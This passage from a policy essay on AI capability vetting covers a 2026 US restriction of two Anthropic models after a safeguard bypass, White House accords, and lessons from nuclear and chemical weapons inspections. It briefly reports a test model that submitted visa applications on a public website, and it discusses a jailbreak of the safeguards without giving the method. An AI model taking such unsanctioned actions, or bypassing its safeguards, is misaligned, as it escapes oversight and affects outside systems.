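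This is a good argument against using capability to decide who is covered, but a weaker one against using it to decide what happens next, because officials can't judge from Calder's spending whether to hold Heron. A law could use spending to determine who must test, define the dangerous ability in words (such as breaking into a utility without human help), and let the agency update the tests and pass marks. Developers would know the current pass mark before they began testing, and Congress would not have to amend the law each time a test became too easy for a new model.

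A vetting law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer can then release the model, a government could end vetting by cutting the agency's budget. If the model stays blocked, the same cut would amount to a ban. The outcome could instead depend on the model's first test result. The developer could release a model that passed as soon as the deadline expired, while one that failed would stay blocked for one more fixed period, during which the developer could pay for a second test by a verifier chosen by the agency.

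## What happened when the United States government restricted models in 2026?

In June 2026, the United States Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. The country had no law for vetting models, and the department relied on export controls, which limit what companies may send or reveal to foreigners. The restriction lasted 18 days. Officials explained little of it publicly, and much of the technical account therefore relies on Anthropic's own statements.

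### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. This was the limited-access step of an escalation ladder, except that Anthropic chose both the step and the users.

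Anthropic says it began working with officials that month on the approach that President Trump adopted on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate models above that threshold as "covered frontier models".

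The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development met the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

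The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets them, and the public can't comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Calder might find out whether Heron meets the criteria after handing it over to them.

Section 3 of the order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and doesn't stop the government from blocking releases under other laws. Section 5 preserves the powers that those laws give to government departments, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

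### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, another Glasswing partner, then reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials, which set off a "frenzied process" inside the administration. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

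Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restriction was necessary. The restriction would last "until further notice".

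An order about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone because export law also covers sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to a French engineer in California counts as exporting them to France.

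Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking connections from abroad, because it needed to know the nationality of every user, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its customers faced the same difficulty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, through company software that sent requests automatically.

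Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few organizations connected if they had already checked their employees' nationalities, but it could not have run a public service that way.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
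| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organizations approved by the government |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### The legal authority

The government did not publish its legal basis. According to Bloomberg, Lutnick cited laws that let officials control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a weaker source, names a section on interim controls for emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Both accounts may be right, since one letter can cite several laws.

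The letter appears to be an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a company without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The legal publication Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

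Lawfare finds the legal framework "at least facially plausible", because the export regulations cover intangible technology as well as goods. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney goes further and calls the government's case persuasive. The attorney reasons that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

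The case is weakest on whether using a model over the internet is an export. When someone in Paris asks Heron about a software bug, the answer goes to Paris but Heron stays on Calder's servers. Commerce could argue that the answer itself is the controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Lutnick restricted the models without identifying any controlled outputs. It adds that he may have been targeting access to answers that didn't exist yet, although Commerce's export bureau has taken the position that potential access is not a release.

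Reddie notes that models with freely downloadable weights have so far not been subject to export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. The controls therefore applied to a model that its developer could switch off in an evening, but not to those models. Commerce lifted the controls with these questions unresolved, so the next developer to receive such a letter won't know whether a court would uphold it.

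### Was the bypass dangerous?

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN) reports that, according to officials, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to Mythos-level capabilities. If this was right, the concern was serious, because anyone with an account could have had abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders.

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The flaws the model had found were few, minor and already known, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over such findings would halt almost every new release.

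On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the company's 12 June statement. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

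Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a lot to lose. A few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation was more than $900 billion. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the agency's view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than the danger of this bypass.

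Dozens of outside security experts sided with Anthropic. SC Media reports that in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also warned that the restriction limited defenders while attackers carried on. The signatories know the subject, but most had apparently not seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, a signatory who had, believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that Anthropic had given it to her and asked for her assessment.

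Anthropic's technical argument is the stronger one on the public evidence. Nobody has shown that the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get from other models, and a restriction prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. But officials had another reason to worry on 12 June, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. A bypass that exposed a harmless ability might therefore have been an early sign that the safeguards could fail more badly. That would justify more testing, and perhaps a hold of a few days during the tests, but not an open-ended restriction without stated reasons.

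### How the restriction ended

The government relaxed the restriction in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected organizations. Lutnick's letter, which Reddie quotes, removed the licence requirement for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access.

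As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back before the version with more. This order makes some sense because Commerce could check the organizations on a list but not the millions of people who might use Fable. The list also solved the nationality problem. If Lutnick had used a list on 12 June, the defenders in Project Glasswing might not have lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter seen by Reuters, and The Indian Express (2026) quotes the conditions. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and "future models". The quoted passage contains no test, deadline or penalty, so it would be hard to establish whether Anthropic had broken the agreement. The most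 far-reaching part of the agreement covers models that didn't exist yet. Lutnick also posted that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after the president had said there was no requirement for approval.

Anthropic also committed on its own to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to provide staff and computing power for the tests and to notify officials of significant bypasses. The executive order had asked for access to models but not specifically to safeguards, which were the subject of the June dispute.

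To address Amazon's finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often and sends them to an older model. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to decide which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

Anthropic acknowledged that developers and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this could be a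 useful trigger if the government adopted it before the next dispute and someone other than the developer did the scoring.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 returned. Gold reports that the White House had asked the company to restrict the model to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview as "government-mandated". CNN's word, "requested", is probably more legally accurate, but it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just restricted a competitor's models.

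OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and Sam Altman said he disliked the idea of the government choosing customers. The wider release followed in July. In this case the government acted on the model's abilities alone, without a report of failed safeguards, so OpenAI could not have avoided the restriction by building better safeguards.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 was due on 1 August and could have replaced these improvised arrangements with a known procedure. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require agencies to keep the rest of the framework secret. Tech Policy Press nevertheless criticizes the government's approach as secretive. Without the public screen it recommends, outsiders can't check whether the government treats equally capable models alike. The Congressional Research Service had identified other gaps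 in July. Major developers might decline to take part, for example, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### Who disclosed what, and which steps the government skipped

Anthropic had disclosed a good deal before the directive. It announced Mythos' abilities in April, warned when it released Fable that people would probably find ways to bypass its safeguards, and says the American government helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the finding that led to the restriction came from Amazon and reached officials through its chief executive, rather than through a coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues had proposed.

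Anthropic may already have had the same evidence. According to iTnews, the company asked Moussouris to assess Amazon's paper before the government imposed the controls. If so, the company and the government were both studying the finding without comparing their conclusions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, three days after the shutdown. A meeting on 12 June might have settled whether other models could do the same things.

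Anthropic could not have known the trigger in advance, because no published rule made a narrow bypass grounds for restricting a model. The only threshold the government had announced was not due until August, and it would be based on a model's cyber abilities rather than the strength of its safeguards. As far as Bloomberg's account shows, Lutnick did not accuse the company in his letter of hiding a result or missing a deadline.

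After a single unconfirmed report, the obvious next step was to give the same task to other models. Commerce could then have required the new classifier as a condition of keeping Fable available, or told Anthropic to block cybersecurity requests until the classifier was ready. Instead it imposed a restriction that took both models away from every customer, and used intermediate steps only when easing that restriction. The government did move quickly after that. The restriction lasted 18 days, well under the 45 that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order, so its main faults were the lack of stated reasons and the excessive scope rather than its length.

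Because the government did not give its reasons, it was also open to suspicion. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns had driven the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Officials could have answered him by publishing the evidence with sensitive details removed.

The episode also gives developers a reason to keep outside researchers away from their products. Anthropic instead set up a public programme through which researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5, but a smaller company that could not survive 18 days without its main product might keep researchers away.

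### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the attacks by AI agents that summer, the government turned to voluntary commitments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump and technology executives announced an accord on 29 September. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems do not hack others "in unintended ways".

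Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. The reported commitments mostly concern how companies check themselves. None requires a company to tell the government that its model has a dangerous capability, so the accord would not have led to Calder's report on Heron.

On 3 December, officials and the signatories added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance, also by 31 January. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but it will be much harder for them to tell whether the minimum standards are any good, because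 these are internal to each company.

The government's demands about incident reporting are firmer. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Less than two weeks later its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story, adds that the task force considers reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The account specifies no sanctions or means of monitoring compliance.

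The warning came with a case that shows why a deadline matters. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August, and another in May. The harm was slight. A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any systems. But the leaders' warning doesn't define how many days make a notification late, while New York's law will at least set a limit of 72 hours.

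A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement, and a White House account of its first official meeting, on 15 October, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. But companies can't safely ignore the task force, because they saw in June that the government could restrict a model without a new law, and they can't predict which late report might lead it to do so again. That risk may well lead them to report more. It may also make them cautious about what they include, since one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers. A written safe harbour for honest reports would reduce that worry.

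Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a reporting system that will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (bypasses of a model's safeguards). Companies could then use it to report findings like Amazon's. The system will still need rules for checking reports before anyone acts on them.

The task force adopted its charter at the October meeting and has 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that the task force must assess the risks and the federal government's responsibilities. The president's science advisers will prepare a separate report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. The NSA's benchmark does not cover biological risks or control of AI models, so the government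 still has not announced a threshold for either.

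## What do weapons declarations show about disclosure and escalation?

When the American government restricted Fable 5, it had no published procedure for getting from a suspicion to a restriction. Arms inspectors have worked with such procedures for decades. A government declares its weapons or nuclear material, inspectors check whether the declaration is complete, and other governments decide how to respond. Their responses have varied widely. Other governments accepted South Africa's account in 1993, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after an Iraqi declaration failed to satisfy inspectors, and Israel attacked Iran in 2025 the day after an unfavourable finding.

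### Iraq's true denial

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes, and of any chemical, biological or nuclear work that it called peaceful.

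Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration, and failure to comply and "cooperate fully", would be a "further material breach", meaning another serious violation of its obligations. Paragraph 1 had already found Iraq in material breach.

The word "and" made the rule ambiguous. If the breach required both parts, Iraq could submit a false declaration and still avoid a further breach by cooperating with inspectors. The US Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion written for the vice president's lawyer, concluded that a false statement or omission was enough by itself. The United Nations' account of the November meeting describes the rule the same way. This reading makes the trigger very sensitive, because a declaration thousands of pages long will almost certainly leave something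 out.

Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages on 7 December, within the deadline. UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council* (2002) reports that Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspectors, found "relatively little" evidence in it. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council on 27 January that the declaration had useful new material on missiles and biotechnology but was mostly a reprint of earlier documents, and that it didn't seem to resolve any of the questions inspectors had left open in 1999.

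| Subject | Iraq's account | The inspectors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Iraq used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988 | An Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for |
| VX nerve agent | A few tonnes of poor quality, never put into weapons | One of Iraq's own documents showed higher purity, and there were signs of use in weapons |
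| Anthrax | About 8,500 litres, all destroyed in 1991 | No convincing evidence of destruction, and strong signs of higher production |
| Material for growing bacteria | Iraq had declared all its imports | A table listing about 650 kg was missing from a resubmitted document, and someone had renumbered the pages |
| Staff of past programmes | About 400 names, and later 80 more | Earlier inspectors knew of more than 3,500 |

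Iraq let the inspectors into every site they asked to see, with one delay. In two months they carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Blix called this cooperation on process and said Iraq also had to cooperate on substance, by presenting weapons to destroy or credible evidence that none remained. The inspectors asked 11 people for private interviews, and none would speak without an Iraqi official present or away from the government's monitoring office. Blix refused to presume either that Iraq possessed prohibited weapons or that it had none.

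Resolution 1441 was much vaguer about what would follow a breach. Inspectors would report it to the Council "for assessment", the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation", and paragraph 13 recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The resolution did not define those consequences or specify whether the Council had to vote again before anyone used force. France, Russia and China declared on the day of the vote that it did not automatically authorise war. The American and British governments later argued that Iraq's breach had revived a 1990 authorisation of force, which the resolution's preamble recalls.

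They had first tried to get a second resolution, but dropped it when they could not win enough support. The draft, which CBS News published, would have had the Council note that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions". The wording of Resolution 1441 seems to favour the French position, since there is little point in an assessment that can't affect the outcome. But the text requires only a meeting, not a decision, and all sides had voted for it knowing that they read it differently.

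The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, after about 16 weeks of work, and the war began the next day. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalled that he had presented the Council with a draft programme for the remaining work on the day the war started.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq's weapons capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the Gulf War. But Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended.

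Iraq's central denial was therefore true, even though parts of the declaration were misleading. The denial failed to convince partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without witnesses and kept, or handed over, few records of the destruction. RFE/RL reports Duelfer's finding that Saddam had also been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the country had any. Even frank interviews with those officers might not have settled the question.

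Calder could end up in a similar position by accident. Suppose its engineers find that one version of Heron can design pathogens, and they delete it overnight without keeping a log. If Calder later told the agency that it had no such model, it would be telling the truth, but the agency could not distinguish the statement from a lie.

### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. That October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty, but it did not tell the agency about them.

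The IAEA wanted to know whether South Africa's list was complete. Officials first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium for the bombs, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The inspectors considered these insufficient and then also obtained the plant's electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant, the history of uranium imports, and the operator's own yearly estimates of missing material. Some records went back to the mid-1970s, although the agency's rules required countries to keep them for only five years.

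The inspectors then calculated a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope but can't create it, so over the plant's lifetime:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers + losses

Suppose a plant enriches 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It makes 2.9 kg of bomb-grade uranium containing 2.6 kg of the isotope, and the other 4.5 kg stays in the leftover "depleted" uranium. If the operator hid half the product, 1.3 kg of uranium-235 would be missing from the accounts. But a small error in measuring the depleted uranium can look similar. If the operator recorded its uranium-235 content as 0.40% when it was 0.45%, about 0.5 kg would seem to be missing, nearly a fifth of the amount in the product.

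South Africa's operators had measured the depleted uranium poorly because it was worth little, and the balance showed a discrepancy. In September 1992, the agency reported that it had found "no evidence" that the list was incomplete, but it could not yet explain the discrepancy.

The inspectors had also asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. Officials told them that a corrugated metal building there was a storeroom and workshop. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons, and the agency learned that Vastrap contained two shafts for underground tests. According to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, a corrugated iron shed had stood over one of the shafts since 1987. This was probably the building the inspectors had visited. They had reported no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap,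 which was correct because South Africa had abandoned the site without testing a bomb there.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to reveal a nuclear weapons programme it had ended before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He may be right about the law, but South Africa had answered a narrow question truthfully while concealing the fact that mattered most to other governments, that it had built nuclear weapons. De Klerk had also ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before he announced that it had existed.

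The agency could still check the most important claim, that all the bomb material was now under inspection. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors audited transfers between the body that made the uranium and the arms company that built the bombs, and found that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. They examined thousands of operating records, which reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant to within normal uncertainty. They also interviewed staff, chose extra sites to visit, compared numbers on surviving bomb parts with construction logs, and watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

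South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or of how it had dismantled its first bomb. The agency also had not resolved the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant, which it gave lower priority because that plant was designed for reactor fuel. It therefore judged only that the uranium figures were "consistent" with the declaration and that no evidence pointed to hidden facilities.

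Other governments accepted this, partly because the uranium accounts did not depend on trusting South Africa. Access also mattered. Stumpf quotes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who took part in the work, stress how much cooperation they needed to get into closed plants and old archives. Politics probably helped too, since South Africa was ending apartheid and wanted to end its international isolation, and no major power had an obvious interest in rejecting its account. The agency carried out just over 150 inspections in South Africa in almost two years, about half as many as Blix's teams carried out in Iraq in two months, so the number of inspections does not explain the different outcomes.

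### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

The IAEA's founding statute separates finding a violation from responding to it. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. If the Board agrees, it calls on the country to comply and reports the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can then authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

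Iran's case shows how slowly this can go.

| Step | What happened in Iran's case |
|---|---|
| Inspectors ask for an explanation | From 2019, the agency sought explanations for uranium particles at places Iran had not declared |
| The Board calls for cooperation | Five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 |
| The Board finds non-compliance | 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions |
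| The Board reports the case to the Security Council | 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions |
| The Security Council responds | Russia and China, which voted against both resolutions, can veto sanctions |

In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its resolution of 12 June, the IAEA Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted some. The agency attributed uranium particles to a secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. The Board noted serious concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, but did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

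The Board also told Iran how to close the case. Iran had to give a credible explanation for the particles, say where the missing material or contaminated equipment was, hand over the documents the agency needed, and give inspectors access to places and samples. Once the agency had verified Iran's answers, the Board would no longer need to consider the matter.

The resolution described a report to the Security Council as "required" but left the timing to be decided later, and the Board took almost 15 months to send it. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) describes the June vote as a warning before a possible referral. The delay could have allowed time for diplomacy, and the resolution endorsed the US-Iran talks then under way.

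### Israel attacked the next day

Iran's government dismissed the June resolution as a "recycled political tool", according to Shafaq News' *Iran condemns IAEA Resolution*, and announced that it would build another enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in.

The Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, accused Israel of using the resolution as a pretext and blamed the agency for a biased report. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had repeated after the attack that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the war by the size of Iran's uranium stock and by recent steps he said Iran had taken towards turning it into weapons, a claim that went well beyond what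 the Board had found.

Israel must have prepared a bombing campaign of that size before the vote, so the one-day gap between the vote and the attack proves little about cause. The vote could still have affected the date, or made the attack easier to defend abroad. Historians would need evidence from inside the Israeli government to establish this, such as a decision to wait for the resolution. The Board also had its own reasons to act, since it had been pressing Iran on the same questions for years. Its finding may have been justified, and Israel may have made use of it anyway.

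When the Board referred the case in September 2026, Iran's Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi also charged that the country's enemies had attacked its facilities, disrupted inspections and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for the resolution, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. He was partly right. A Board resolution from that June, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), criticised Iran for a year in which inspectors had no access to its uranium, and that year began with the bombing. But Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* points out that the original finding predates the war, and the attacks can't explain Iran's failure to answer questions from 2019.

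The agency has known less since the attacks. Before them, it calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that the fate of this stock has been uncertain since. Pressure from the Board did not restore access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites when the Board passed another resolution in November 2025.

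### What an AI law can borrow

Iraq had to account for its weapons because it had once had them and had obstructed earlier inspectors. A frontier developer usually hasn't done anything comparable, so an AI law should divide the burden of proof. Calder should have to account for whatever it controls, including test logs, saved versions of Heron and any deletions. The agency should have to show why a remaining gap in that account matters before it imposes more than a short hold. Otherwise it could restrict Calder indefinitely for failing to prove that Heron lacks a capability, which Calder couldn't prove however many attacks Heron failed at in testing.

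Officials should be careful about treating cooperation or refusal as evidence of whether a developer is hiding something. South Africa gave inspectors wide access in 1992 while hiding a former weapons programme, and Iraq withheld evidence although it had no stockpiles. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that Calder is hiding a test result, and Calder refuses to let its engineers give interviews. If 80% of developers with something to hide would refuse, but so would 40% of honest ones worried about trade secrets, the refusal raises the chance to only 67%. That is a good reason to order the interviews but not to withdraw Heron.

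The nuclear agency's separation of findings from responses is worth copying, with a deadline at each step. The verifier would report what Heron did in its tests, and a different official would decide how to respond. The verifier's report should also state what it has not established, as Grossi did about Iran after the bombing began. This would help the public notice if a politician claimed more than the verifier had found, but it can't stop someone with other powers from acting on the finding, as Israel did.

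A developer also needs a credible way to clear itself. The Board gave Iran a usable list of tasks, but Blix's draft programme for Iraq reached the Council too late to matter. Even with a clear list, a country has little reason to cooperate if it expects to be attacked anyway. Calder would likewise have little reason to meet the conditions for lifting a restriction if it expected officials to keep Heron off the market regardless.

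### Where the comparison fails

The uranium balance worked because nobody can copy uranium. If South Africa had kept enough for a bomb, that amount would have been missing from the balance. Calder could copy Heron's weights onto a few drives and hand the original to inspectors, and nothing would be missing. Computing records might show that Calder had trained a large model, but not how many copies existed. Inspectors who watched Calder delete the weights would know only that one copy was gone.

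Disabling a model is also harder than disabling a test shaft. The agency and South Africa agreed that the shafts were useless once restoring them would be harder or more expensive than building new ones. By that standard, a safeguard disables a dangerous ability in Heron only if removing the safeguard costs more than training an equally capable model. Safeguards on a model with downloadable weights would almost certainly not meet this standard, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

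Bomb-grade uranium that inspectors have weighed and sealed will be the same next year, but a finding about Heron can go out of date as soon as Calder retrains it or users get better tools. A single declaration like Iraq's would therefore work poorly for AI, even if it were honest, and a finding that clears Heron should expire on a stated date.

In other ways, AI is easier to inspect than weapons. Inspectors can't set off a country's bombs to see whether they work. Although easy copying makes Heron hard to count, it also lets a verifier run thousands of copies and repeat any test that Calder disputes.

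Iraq, South Africa and Iran were sovereign states, whereas Calder is a company whose government can search its offices, fine it and switch off its product without a war. Calder can also appeal to a court, which Iraq could not do in practice. Selling a capable model is legal, so when Calder reports that Heron can attack water systems, it isn't admitting to having a banned weapon. Because of these differences, a domestic AI regime can use much milder steps than the Security Council had available in 2003. The differences would largely disappear if one state demanded disclosure from another, since deterrence and the threat of force could again affect what each side was willing to reveal.

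## Could states demand capability disclosure from one another?

California can fine Calder for a false report because Calder does business there, but a rival government has no such authority. To learn what Heron can do, it has to spy on Calder, reach an agreement with Calder's government, or threaten to act unless it gets an answer.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

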